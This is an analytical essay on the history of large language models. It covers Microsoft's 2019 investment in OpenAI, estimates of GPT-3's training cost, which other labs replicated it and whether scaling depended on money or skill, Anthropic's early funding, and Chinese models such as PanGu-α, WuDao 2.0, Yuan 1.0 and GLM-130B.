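The strongest argument for paying was that OpenAI might otherwise move to Amazon. One executive reported that OpenAI's people had been seen "across the lake", in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters. Scott worried that they might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Microsoft on the way out. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would move to Amazon and produce a big innovation there. Scott wanted OpenAI's goodwill, but was not sure it was worth what Altman was asking. By January the manager responsible for the account could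 not find anyone inside Microsoft to sponsor a larger deal, and the company did not pursue one.

These doubts were reasonable given what the executives knew. Altman was offering them a program that played a video game, with no right to use the results. Microsoft's refusal to pay did not stop the research. OpenAI instead rented computers for the project from Google, the company its founders had set out to counterbalance, and in April 2019 OpenAI's program beat the reigning world champions.

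### What changed by July 2019

Microsoft changed its mind because of Google's language models. In 2018 Google released BERT, a transformer that learned to fill in words missing from a text and was very good at tasks such as matching questions to answers. On 12 June 2019 Scott wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, about Microsoft's attempt to make its own copy. *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019) is the public version of the exchange, with long passages blacked out.

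Scott admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they competed over "game-playing" stunts. He took them more seriously once they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily replicate. Microsoft had Google's design for the largest version of BERT, which had 340 million parameters, but needed about six months to train it because its computer systems were inadequate. Google had already had the model for at least six months when Microsoft began, so it had a year to put it to use and start on larger ones. Scott saw the results in a test of how well search engines answered questions, where Google had just gained 10 percentage points, and in Gmail's suggestions for finishing sentences, which were getting "scarily good".

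He described Microsoft as "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. He said it had very good researchers, but its core teams were small and had modest ambitions, so even with more money they would need time to learn. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, saying it explained "why I want us to do this".

*A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) traces the email's release to the Google antitrust case. Its exhibit number, DX0680, suggests that Google's lawyers introduced it, and it would have suited Google to show that Microsoft fell behind through its own lack of ambition. Scott had no such purpose when he wrote it. The email also bears on whether advanced AI was inevitable, because it shows that money and public research were not enough without engineers who had practice at training large networks.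 Microsoft, one of the richest software companies in the world, took half a year to copy a model less than a five-hundredth the size of GPT-3, even with a published design to follow.

Gates, unlike Scott, wanted Microsoft "to just do our own" instead of betting on OpenAI, according to Nadella's testimony. Nadella said he and Scott overruled Gates because they thought OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models was more promising than the alternatives. He gave that explanation years after ChatGPT had proved him right, but Scott's email supports it. GeekWire reported that Nadella called the investment a "one-way door" at the trial. Microsoft could not afford to build two supercomputers, so helping OpenAI meant giving its own researchers less computing power.

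Meanwhile, in March 2019, OpenAI had created a "capped-profit" company that other companies could invest in and that the charity controlled. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the charity (Fortune, 2019). An investment of $1 billion could therefore return up to $100 billion. Hood remarked that the cap was larger than 90 per cent of public companies and so neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to earn more from the computing OpenAI would buy.

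Microsoft and OpenAI announced the deal in July 2019. Microsoft would invest $1 billion, with an option to invest a second billion. In exchange, it would be OpenAI's only cloud provider and could sell products based on OpenAI's technology. Microsoft had supplied 85 per cent of the money invested in the new company, which gave it a veto over major decisions such as a merger. If the whole $1 billion counted towards that share, the other investors together had supplied about $180 million.

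Microsoft was worried about Amazon as a rival in 2018 and about Google in 2019. None of the reasons that Scott, Nadella, Hood or Zander gave in the published emails involved China.

### Would GPT-3 have come without the billion?

OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model that first showed how much could be achieved through size alone, in May 2020. Nadella told the jury that Microsoft had backed a lab that no one else was willing to fund. If he was right, GPT-3 depended on Microsoft's decision to fund OpenAI. Microsoft's co-founder opposed that decision, and the company had effectively decided against funding the lab eighteen months earlier.

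A good deal of evidence supports him. Altman testified that OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 but got just under $50 million, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. After Musk stopped giving, it had run "on a shoestring". Musk wrote in December 2018 that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed billions a year "immediately or forget it". Microsoft also provided the GPU cluster on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. Scott's trouble with BERT shows that such machines were hard to set up, even for a company with plenty of hardware. A lab that depends on donations may also put off a large experiment that might fail, which a lab with a billion dollars can afford to run.

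The best evidence on the other side is an email Altman sent to Musk on 17 December 2018, seven months before the investment, saying that OpenAI "should have enough for the next ~2 years even with aggressive growth". GPT-3 appeared seventeen months later, within that period. Altman had some reason to sound confident, since he was writing to a former donor who had predicted his failure, and he could not have budgeted for a model that nobody had yet planned. But by most estimates GPT-3's final training run cost only several million dollars, a small part of what OpenAI raised even in 2018, when fundraising was disappointing. In private notes from November 2017, Brockman also put OpenAI's needs for 2018 at $150 million at the very most, and thought that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster".

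OpenAI also had other places to look for money:

- Amazon had given it cheap computing before, and Microsoft's executives thought in 2018 that it might do so again. It did sign a $38 billion computing deal with OpenAI in November 2025, but by then OpenAI was an excellent customer and the risk was much smaller.
- Google was renting computers to OpenAI until Altman arranged to move back to Microsoft in late 2018. It would probably have gone on renting them at a normal price. A large subsidy for a competitor in language models is much harder to imagine.
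- Wealthy individuals had already given tens of millions. Besides Hoffman and Moskovitz, they included Gabe Newell, whose company makes Dota 2. Brockman reported in January 2018 that the people he and Sutskever had approached had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing, which the charity could not yet offer them.
- The other investors in the capped-profit company had put in roughly $180 million, many times the cost of training GPT-3.
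- Tesla could have paid, but Musk would have been in charge.

Nadella's claim is therefore too strong for a model of GPT-3's size. He made it as head of a company defending an enormous return on its investment, and his colleagues had feared losing OpenAI to Amazon. The claim is much more plausible if it means that nobody else was ready to commit a billion dollars in 2019, since Musk's is the only other offer of that size in the published documents.

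If Nadella had followed Gates's advice, OpenAI would probably have raised a few hundred million dollars from private investors and rented its computers from Google or Amazon. GPT-3 might then have appeared on time, or up to about a year late if OpenAI had struggled to get enough chips in one place or had trained a smaller model first. The delay would have grown with later models, which cost far more to train. In September 2020 OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, a move Musk called "the opposite of open". Without a dominant investor, OpenAI would have had less reason to promise its best model to a single company.

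## What GPT-3 cost, and who else could have paid for it

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, fifteen months after it announced GPT-2. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Amodei, who helped lead the work, said in a statement that the team had set out to make a language model ten times larger than any before it. GPT-3 could often do a task when given a description and a few examples, while earlier models usually needed further training on thousands of examples. Whether another organisation could have built it depends partly on the price. Estimates run from about $2 million to almost $50 million, mainly because people mean different things by "cost".

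### Three prices for one model

The cost of the final training run is the value of the computing time that produced the finished model. The hardware cost is the purchase price of the chips, servers and network equipment, which someone must buy before any training can start. The development cost covers the final run, test models, failed attempts and the pay of everyone who worked on the project. Keeping a laboratory open costs even more, because it also pays for projects that lead nowhere.

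Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, give a way to estimate each of these. For the purchase price, they start with a single chip:

purchase price per chip = chip price × server factor × network factor

The rest of the server added 54 to 69 per cent to the price of each of the three Nvidia chips they could check. They estimate that the network joining the servers added another 23 per cent.

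Chips are still valuable when a training run ends, so the run uses up only part of their price. That part is the amortised cost. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses value as newer chips offer more computing for the same money, which leaves it with about 72 per cent of its value after a year. If a lab starts training t years after it could first get the chips, then:

value at start = purchase price per chip × e^(−0.32t)

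amortised cost = value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, and a year has 8,760 hours. Electricity comes on top. A simpler method uses the prices at which cloud companies rent out chips:

rental cost = price per chip-hour × chip-hours

Cottier and colleagues applied these formulas to models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. Since 2016 the amortised cost of such models has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year (90 per cent confidence interval: 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. Rental costs grew at nearly the same rate but were twice as high on average.

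For GPT-4, they put the amortised cost at $40 million and the purchase price of the hardware at $800 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) used rental prices and estimated $78 million. The gap is wider for Google's Gemini Ultra, at $30 million amortised and $191 million rented. Comparing one model's rental cost with another's amortised cost can therefore suggest a trend that doesn't exist.

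In the four projects that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail, researchers and engineers accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the development cost, including their shares in the company. Computing hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent, and energy only 2 to 6 per cent. These figures are rough, because Cottier and colleagues had to guess how much of each contributor's time went into the model. They also warn that an individual estimate of amortised cost can be wrong by a factor of three or four.

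### GPT-3 worked through

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives:

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ operations

OpenAI used Nvidia's V100 chip and measured how fast it ran. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, published the result, which was 24.6 trillion operations a second. The V100 can in theory manage 125 trillion, so OpenAI got about a fifth of what it could do. At the measured speed:

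3.15 × 10²³ ÷ (24.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.28 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds ≈ 3.6 million chip-hours

Ten thousand chips would finish training GPT-3 in about 15 days. Microsoft had built OpenAI a single system with 10,000 GPUs, according to NVIDIA in May 2020. But according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI trained the model on only part of a Microsoft cluster. The run may therefore have used fewer chips and taken longer, but the total chip-hours would be the same.

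The best-known estimate of GPT-3's training cost, $4.6 million, comes from a company that rents out GPUs. In *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* (June 2020), Li used the lowest price available, $1.50 an hour for a V100 on a long contract, and had to assume that each V100 ran at 28 trillion operations a second. At the speed OpenAI measured, the same price gives $5.3 million. The AI Index estimate of $4.3 million, reproduced in Voronoi's *The Training Costs of AI Models Over Time*, implies a price of about $1.20 an hour at that measured speed.

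Amortisation gives a much lower figure. A V100 cost $11,458 in 2018. Multiplying by 1.69 to include its share of the server and by 1.23 for the network gives about $23,800. If OpenAI started training in March 2020, about 1.7 years after the chip became available, each one was worth nearly $14,000 by then. The run used 3.6 million chip-hours, or about 406 chip-years, so the hardware lost about $1.8 million in value. Patterson and colleagues put the electricity at 1,287 megawatt-hours, which would add about $90,000 at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour and bring the total to about $1.9 million.

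By this estimate, an hour on a V100 cost its owner about 50 cents, while Li's customer paid $1.50. Electricity accounts for less than 3 cents of the difference. The rest covers the building, its staff, the hours when nobody rents the chip, and the cloud company's profit. The amortised cost also applies only if the owner has other work for the machine as soon as the run ends. An organisation that bought 10,000 chips only to train GPT-3 would have had to spend about $240 million, or 130 times the amortised cost of the run. OpenAI did not have to buy the chips, because Microsoft's $1 billion investment came with the use of its data centres.

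Developing GPT-3 cost more than its final training run. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, which together used 14 per cent as much computing as the final run, and it must have run experiments that it never described. Cottier and colleagues estimate from the records of similar projects that a developer's total computing is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a middle value of 2.2. They put GPT-3's hardware cost over the whole project at $4 million. If hardware was 47 to 64 per cent of the total cost, the project cost between $6 million and $9 million.

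Ben Cottier had earlier made much higher estimates. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, his report for Rethink Priorities finished in late 2022, put the cost of GPT-3's final run at $12 million and of all the computing behind it at $49 million. The $12 million works out at about $3.40 a chip-hour, more than twice the market price Li found. At Li's price, with the 2.2 multiplier and a few million dollars for staff, the whole project would have cost about $15 million. A range of $6 million to $15 million seems fair. OpenAI had raised more than that even in 2018, a disappointing year.

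The team was still short of computing power. OpenAI tried to remove test questions from the training text so that GPT-3 could not memorise the answers, but a bug in the filter left some in. The researchers wrote that the cost made it "not feasible to retrain the model". They may have meant computing time as much as money, since other projects at OpenAI needed the same chips.

### What other large models cost

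The table compares GPT-3 with GPT-2 and the best-known large models that Western labs announced before 2023. Most of the amortised costs come from Epoch AI, the research group where Cottier and most of his co-authors work, and most of the rental costs from the AI Index. Both GPT-2 costs are GPT-3's costs scaled down in proportion to the computing used, so they are rough estimates.

| Model and developer | Announced | Training compute (operations) | Amortised cost | Rental cost |
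|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, OpenAI | February 2019 | 2 × 10²¹ | about $12,000 | about $27,000 |
| GPT-3, OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $1.9 million | $4.3 million |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | $4 million | $6.4 million |
| Gopher, DeepMind | December 2021 | 5.5–6.3 × 10²³ | $600,000 | no estimate |
| PaLM, Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | $3 million | $12.4 million |
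| OPT-175B, Meta | May 2022 | 4.3 × 10²³ | $700,000 | $1.5 million |
| BLOOM, BigScience | July 2022 | 4–6 × 10²³ | $800,000 | $2 million |

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives a lower compute figure for Gopher than Epoch AI does. The GPT-2 figure comes from Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024).

Gopher took more computing to train than GPT-3 but appears to have cost a third as much. DeepMind trained it on Google's own chips, called TPUs, which Google does not sell. Cottier and colleagues estimate that each one cost Google about $5,000, less than half the price of a V100. The estimate is uncertain, but it suggests Google could have trained a model like GPT-3 more cheaply than anyone else.

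These estimates can be checked against Meta's OPT-175B and BigScience's BLOOM, whose developers published what they spent. Meta's engineers recorded 793.5 hours of training at about $2,500 an hour, or nearly $2 million, which is close to the rental estimate and almost three times the amortised one. BLOOM had a computing grant of about €3 million, and its final run used 37 per cent of the project's energy, so that run cost about $1.2 million. The amortised figures in the table may therefore be too low, but probably not by enough to change which organisations could have paid.

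Costs have since risen much higher. Epoch AI lists 200,000 chips for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. The chips would have cost $6.4 billion at about $32,000 each, the price implied by the estimates for GPT-4's hardware. If the trend in amortised cost has continued, the largest training run at the end of 2026 costs about $1 billion.

### Who repeated GPT-3 outside China

Several Chinese organisations trained models of similar size between 2021 and 2022. Elsewhere, at least seven groups did so within about two years:

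- DeepMind finished training Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, in December 2020. This was only seven months after the GPT-3 paper, though DeepMind waited another year to announce it.
- Naver, a South Korean internet company, announced HyperCLOVA in May 2021. It had 204 billion parameters and worked mainly in Korean.
- AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, released Jurassic-1-Jumbo in August 2021, with 178 billion parameters.
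- Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG in October 2021, with 530 billion.
- Google announced PaLM in April 2022, with 540 billion.
- Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022. Its engineers deliberately copied GPT-3's size and let researchers apply for the finished model.
- BigScience, an international group of researchers that the company Hugging Face organised, released BLOOM in July 2022. French state agencies supplied the computing, and anyone could download the model.

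The models varied in quality. Epoch AI estimates that HyperCLOVA took about two thirds as much computing as GPT-3, and PaLM eight times as much. PaLM was clearly better than GPT-3. Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities counted OPT-175B as a successful copy because it scored only about 2 per cent lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests. He later conceded in an online discussion that he had missed important evidence on whether OPT-175B matched GPT-3.

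AI21 Labs is the most surprising company on the list because it had raised $34.5 million when it announced its model, Jurassic-1-Jumbo, about a quarter of what donors gave OpenAI's charity. Epoch AI estimates the model's amortised cost at $800,000, and AI21 had no partner of Microsoft's size paying for it. A small company with a capable team could therefore afford such a model in 2021.

### Discovery or imitation?

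The many repetitions of GPT-3 in so short a time are weak evidence of simultaneous invention, because every group on the list could read the GPT-3 paper, with its design and training settings, before finishing its own model. Rethink Priorities looked for cases where two groups had reached the result independently and found little sign of any. It ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up the later models, ahead of donated computing and free software.

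DeepMind comes closest to being an independent inventor. Geoffrey Irving has said that DeepMind began enlarging its language models soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, seven months before the GPT-3 paper. He also said that GPT-3 gave the work an organisational push. Even the early start was not wholly independent, because Irving brought what he had learned at OpenAI.

Other companies were moving in the same direction more slowly. Nvidia trained a language model with 8.3 billion parameters in 2019, and Microsoft trained one with 17 billion in early 2020. Doubling the size improved results on a difficult test, which asks for the last word of a passage, by only 1.5 per cent. Some researchers took this as evidence that making hardware and data many times larger was "not the path forward", so a company judging by that result had a respectable scientific reason to stop. GPT-3 then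 beat the previous record on the test by 8 percentage points, and by 18 when given worked examples first.

Google is the clearest example of an organisation that had the means to build GPT-3 but did not. Patterson and colleagues list the computing used for several of its projects. In December 2019 Google trained Meena, a chatbot with only 2.6 billion parameters, for 30 days on 1,024 chips. That took 1.1 × 10²³ operations, more than a third of what GPT-3 needed. In April 2020 it trained a translation system with more than 600 billion parameters. The system needed much less computing than its size suggests because it was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each word.

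Before OpenAI published anything about GPT-3, Google had therefore used nearly as much computing as GPT-3 for one model and more than three times as many parameters in another. It had not combined the two in a large general-purpose language model. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who worked on language models, has said that labs like Google clearly had the resources to build one before OpenAI did, but it might not have been a priority.

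Rethink Priorities estimated that if OpenAI had kept its papers on GPT-3 and the scaling laws to itself, it would have been six months before another group discovered the scaling laws or built a model with GPT-3's abilities, with a 90 per cent range of one to eighteen months. The estimate rests largely on Cottier's judgement after interviews and exchanges with about 30 specialists. It assumes that OpenAI would still have existed and GPT-2 would still have been public. Without those, the wait would probably have been longer.

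A cruder estimate of the delay extrapolates from the growth in model size. Nvidia's model with 8.3 billion parameters and Microsoft's with 17 billion came out about six months apart. If size had kept doubling every six months, it would have taken about 20 months to get from 17 billion to 175 billion, which would have been in the autumn of 2021. That is about a year and a half after GPT-3 appeared, at the upper end of Rethink Priorities' range. However, two models are a thin basis for a trend, and companies might have given up after another small improvement.

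The repetitions are good evidence that GPT-3 did not depend on a secret that only OpenAI could discover, but much weaker evidence that somebody else would have made the tenfold jump in size in 2020. Larger language models were on their way, but OpenAI chose to skip several intermediate steps, and most other developers followed once they knew the result.

### Were money, skill or willingness scarce?

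GPT-3's low cost supports the interpretation that AI developers before 2022 were short of willingness and engineering skill, and that capital hardly mattered. Thousands of companies and most governments could have spent $15 million on an experiment.

This reading fits the largest laboratories well. Rethink Priorities concluded that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, and lacked only the insight that such models would be useful and that the benefits of size were predictable. DeepMind had shown years earlier that it would pay for large experiments. Rahman, Owen and You list AI models that took more than 10²³ operations, from AlphaGo to Gemini, which shows that DeepMind used that much computing on a board game before anybody used as much on text.

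Skill was scarce too. As Li pointed out, GPT-3's parameters fill 700 gigabytes of memory in the standard format, and the largest GPU of the time held 48. Engineers had to split the model across many chips and keep them working together. Rethink Priorities estimated that a team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion parameters or more. Few people had worked on models that large by 2020. Microsoft's struggle to copy BERT in 2019 shows that even a very rich company could lack the necessary skill.

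Money could make up for some lack of skill. Rethink Priorities estimated that in 2022 a group with $2 million for computing could reproduce GPT-3 only if it had the talent and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories. With $10 million, about four people with two years of combined experience might manage it, because they could afford mistakes and wasted chip time.

Outside the large companies, capital mattered a great deal. EleutherAI, a volunteer group with plenty of enthusiasm and growing expertise, set out to replicate GPT-3 but depended on free computing from CoreWeave, a cloud company. In February 2022 EleutherAI released a model with 20 billion parameters, trained with about a third of GPT-3's computing, but it never reached GPT-3's full size. Rethink Priorities was 85 per cent confident that no university, volunteer group, very small company or government laboratory had independently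 built a publicly known equivalent in the two years after GPT-3. Across all the groups it studied, it ranked access to computing as the main obstacle and expertise as the second.

Capital was therefore plentiful for perhaps a dozen companies and almost no one else. Many of the people most eager to build such a model could not afford it, and Google, which could, had other priorities. OpenAI was unusual because it had both people who believed in scaling up models and, from 2019, a partner with a suitable computer.

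GPT-3 also changed what investors and executives were willing to pay for. In *The Billion Dollar AI Problem That Just Keeps Scaling*, Bryan Catanzaro, who led applied research at Nvidia, said it was entirely possible that within five years a company would spend $1 billion on computing for one language model. In 2021, a newcomer could still enter the field for a few million dollars if it found backers who believed in the technology. Belfield wrote in 2024 that the training runs expected by 2030 would be out of reach for every start-up, university and open-source group.

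### Anthropic's first investors

Anthropic was the most important newcomer. Dario Amodei and several colleagues who had worked on GPT-3 and the scaling laws left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded the company in early 2021. That May, it announced that it had raised $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind a decade earlier, led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also took part.

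Anthropic had no product, but its $124 million in funding was many times what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Its founders had the skill most others lacked, and could point to GPT-3 as proof. By December 2021 the company had published research on a language model with 52 billion parameters.

Anthropic raised another $580 million in April 2022. About $500 million of this came from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX and people connected with it. Bankman-Fried, like Tallinn and Moskovitz, was worried that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of stealing billions of dollars from its customers. If FTX had collapsed a year earlier, Anthropic would have had to find most of its second round elsewhere, before ChatGPT had drawn ordinary investors to the field.

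Anthropic's funding shows that a small group of people who feared AI were still able to pay for a leading laboratory in 2021 and 2022. It is weaker evidence about 2019, when investors could not yet see from GPT-3 what they might be buying. OpenAI's founders had to raise money with a program that played Dota 2, while Anthropic's founders had already built GPT-3, which other laboratories were trying to copy.

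### If OpenAI had taken a smaller step

OpenAI could realistically have trained a model of 20 or 30 billion parameters in 2020 and waited to see the results. Such a model would have been the largest dense language model in the world, and nobody would have thought it timid. It would also have cost much less and left more of Microsoft's machine free for other research.

A model like GPT-3 would then probably have appeared between six months and two years later. OpenAI might well have built it as its next step. DeepMind was already building larger language models, as were Microsoft and Nvidia, which had the hardware. Google could have overtaken all of them within months if its leaders had changed their minds.

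Falling prices make a much longer delay unlikely. Nvidia's A100 chip was up to six times as efficient as the V100 for this work. Nvidia released it two weeks before OpenAI published GPT-3, so that improvement did not depend on GPT-3's success. In March 2022 DeepMind published scaling laws showing that a smaller model trained on more text could match GPT-3 with about a third of the computing. DeepMind might not have discovered them so soon without GPT-3 to improve on. But even with the new chips alone, the final training run would have cost less than $2 million by 2022, and far more research managers could have approved it without asking their chief executive.

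Fear of China does not seem to have motivated the groups that replicated GPT-3 elsewhere. Naver wanted a model that worked well in Korean, and Meta and BigScience wanted researchers to be able to study a model that no private company controlled.

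## Chinese language models from 2020 to 2022

The first Chinese response to GPT-3 appeared in December 2020, six months after OpenAI's paper. In *CPM*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2020) described a language model with 2.6 billion parameters, which they believed was the largest for Chinese. It was less than twice the size of GPT-2, which was almost two years old by then. Less than five months later, Huawei had a model with 207 billion parameters.

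Zhang and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory, wrote that GPT-3 was hard to use for Chinese because 93 per cent of the words in its training text were English and OpenAI had not released its parameters. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) gives similar reasons for building Huawei's model. OpenAI also did not offer its service in China. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) quotes a BAAI expert who warned that such limits could become a "technological blockade". The first Chinese models were therefore partly substitutes for a product that people in China could not buy.

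These are the best-known large models that Chinese labs announced before ChatGPT:

| Model | Announced | Developers | Chips | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPM | December 2020 | Tsinghua, BAAI | 64 Nvidia V100 | 2.6 billion, dense | 100 GB, Chinese |
| M6 | March 2021 | Alibaba, Tsinghua | 128 Nvidia A100 | 100 billion, mixture of experts | 292 GB of text and 1.9 TB of images |
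| PanGu-α | April 2021 | Huawei, Recurrent AI, Peking University, Peng Cheng Lab | 2,048 Huawei Ascend 910 | 207 billion, dense | 1.1 TB, Chinese |
| WuDao 2.0 | June 2021 | BAAI and partners | No paper | 1.75 trillion, mixture of experts | No paper |
| Yuan 1.0 | October 2021 | Inspur | 2,128 GPUs of an unnamed make | 246 billion, dense | 5 TB, Chinese |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | Baidu, Peng Cheng Lab | Nvidia V100 and Huawei Ascend 910 | 260 billion, dense | 4 TB, Chinese |
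| GLM-130B | August 2022 | Tsinghua, Zhipu AI | 768 Nvidia A100 | 130 billion, dense | About 2.5 TB, Chinese and English |

Developers had to assemble much of their Chinese training text themselves because existing collections were too small. Huawei filtered nearly 80 terabytes of raw data down to 1.1 terabytes, and the server maker Inspur filtered about 850 terabytes down to 5. Both companies removed advertisements and junk, as well as pages that contained words from lists of sensitive terms. Huawei's list had 724 entries and Inspur's had 9,759.

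### Why 1.75 trillion parameters were not ten times GPT-3

WuDao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, and a headline in Forbes called it "bigger, stronger, faster AI from China". But the two numbers measure different things. GPT-3 is a dense model, so it uses all 175 billion parameters for every token. WuDao 2.0 was a mixture-of-experts model. Some layers of such a model contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small network called a router picks one or two of them for each token. The other experts do no work on that token. The rule for training compute then becomes:

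C ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

*GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022), written by a team that had worked on WuDao, reports that WuDao had 480 experts. If the experts held nearly all of its 1.75 trillion parameters, each had about 3.6 billion. A token processed by one or two experts would then have used roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters, and training on the same amount of text as GPT-3 would have taken 2 to 4 per cent as much computation. The true figure is unknown because, according to Ding and Xiao, no paper clearly describes the full model.

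*M6* (Lin, Men and colleagues, 2021) introduced Alibaba's model for Chinese text and images, the largest version of which had 100 billion parameters. Alibaba reached 1 trillion parameters in May 2021 and 10 trillion in October. According to Ding and Xiao, the 10-trillion version was trained on 512 V100 chips for ten days, or about 123,000 chip-hours. GPT-3 took 3.6 million chip-hours on the same type of chip. The 10-trillion version therefore had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but used about a thirtieth of the chip time.

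The extra experts still let a model store more knowledge with little extra computation per token, and many of the strongest models since 2023 have had this design. In 2021, though, it was unproven. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ERNIE 3.0 Titan*, wrote that as far as they knew, no such model had outperformed dense ones. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Yuan 1.0*, knew of no case where such a model had been used without further training for each task, and working without that training was GPT-3's main strength. Both teams were promoting their own dense models, but the Tsinghua researchers who had worked on WuDao also chose a dense model for their next project because they wanted high accuracy.

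WuDao 2.0 was also a family of models. *CPM-2* (2021) describes its main language model, which came in a dense version with 11 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts version with 198 billion. Other models in the family generated images or matched them with text. At its 2021 conference, BAAI claimed records on nine international tests for WuDao 2.0, probably set by different models in the family. Ding and Xiao call the release overhyped.

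### Comparing the models by compute

Training compute is a fairer measure of size. The table estimates it for the dense models with the usual rule, 6 × parameters × tokens. The table also includes an earlier Baidu model, *ERNIE 3.0* (2021).

| Dense model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (operations) | Share of GPT-3's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 100% |
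| CPM | 2.6 billion | 63 billion | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 0.3% |
| PanGu-α | 207 billion | about 40 billion | 5.0 × 10²² | 16% |
| ERNIE 3.0 | 10 billion | 375 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 7% |
| Yuan 1.0 | 246 billion | 180 billion | 2.7 × 10²³ | 84% |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | 260 billion | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| GLM-130B | 130 billion | 400 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 99% |

Inspur's Yuan 1.0 came close to GPT-3's training compute a little over 16 months after OpenAI's paper but did not reach it, though it is often credited with passing GPT-3. Wu and colleagues reported 4,095 petaflop-days of training, against 3,640 for GPT-3. (A petaflop-day is a million billion operations a second for a day.) They counted eight operations per parameter for each token of training text, instead of six, because their software repeated part of each calculation to save memory. GPT-3's figure leaves out such repeats, which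 add nothing to what a model learns. Counted the same way, Yuan 1.0 took about 3,070 petaflop-days.

Huawei may have exceeded GPT-3's training compute earlier, although the evidence is against it. Ding and Xiao write that the company stopped training PanGu-α after 40 billion tokens. The schedule in Huawei's own paper is much longer. It has 130,000 steps of 2,048 passages each and another 130,000 of 1,024, with 1,024 tokens in every passage. That adds up to about 409 billion tokens, which would have taken about 5.1 × 10²³ operations, 60 per cent more than GPT-3 took. If Huawei had completed this schedule, it would have overtaken GPT-3 in compute within a year, using chips of its own design.

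PanGu-α's results suggest that its training was cut short. Its loss was 2.49, only 3.5 per cent below that of a version with 13 billion parameters. The full schedule would have used over 70 times as much compute as the smaller version, which should have cut the loss by almost a fifth under OpenAI's scaling laws. The comparison is rough because the two versions trained on different mixtures of text. Zeng and colleagues at Huawei also describe the model as under-trained. Halfway through training, they moved half of the chips to other experiments. Ding and Xiao see the short run as a sign that Chinese labs lacked computing power. They also cite PLUG, an Alibaba model that was supposed to train for 120 days but trained for only 35.

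Nobody can place Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan on this scale because Sun and colleagues reported their results while it was still training. It would have needed about 200 billion tokens to match GPT-3's training compute. Ding and Xiao say it trained for 28 days on 2,048 V100s, which would be enough, but Sun and colleagues give that figure as an estimate of what GPT-3 would need.

The first Chinese model that clearly reached GPT-3's training compute was therefore GLM-130B. Tsinghua finished training it on 3 July 2022, 25 months after the GPT-3 paper, and released it in August. Ding and Xiao's estimate of its compute is about seven times lower, apparently because they counted 96 chips, while the Tsinghua paper reports 96 servers with eight chips each.

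### When a Chinese model was as good as GPT-3

Compute is only a rough guide to quality, and the early Chinese papers are hard to compare with OpenAI's. Huawei ran most of its standard tests on versions with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters, and for the largest version it mainly published samples of poems, summaries and dialogue. Inspur reported a lower training loss for Yuan 1.0 than for GPT-3, 1.64 against 1.73, but this does not show that Yuan 1.0 was better, because loss depends on the language and on how a developer divides text into tokens. Inspur also asked 83 people to distinguish the model's writing from human writing, some of it by famous authors. They were right 49 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. That is impressive for short passages, but Wu and colleagues admit that the model began to repeat itself in articles of more than 1,000 characters.

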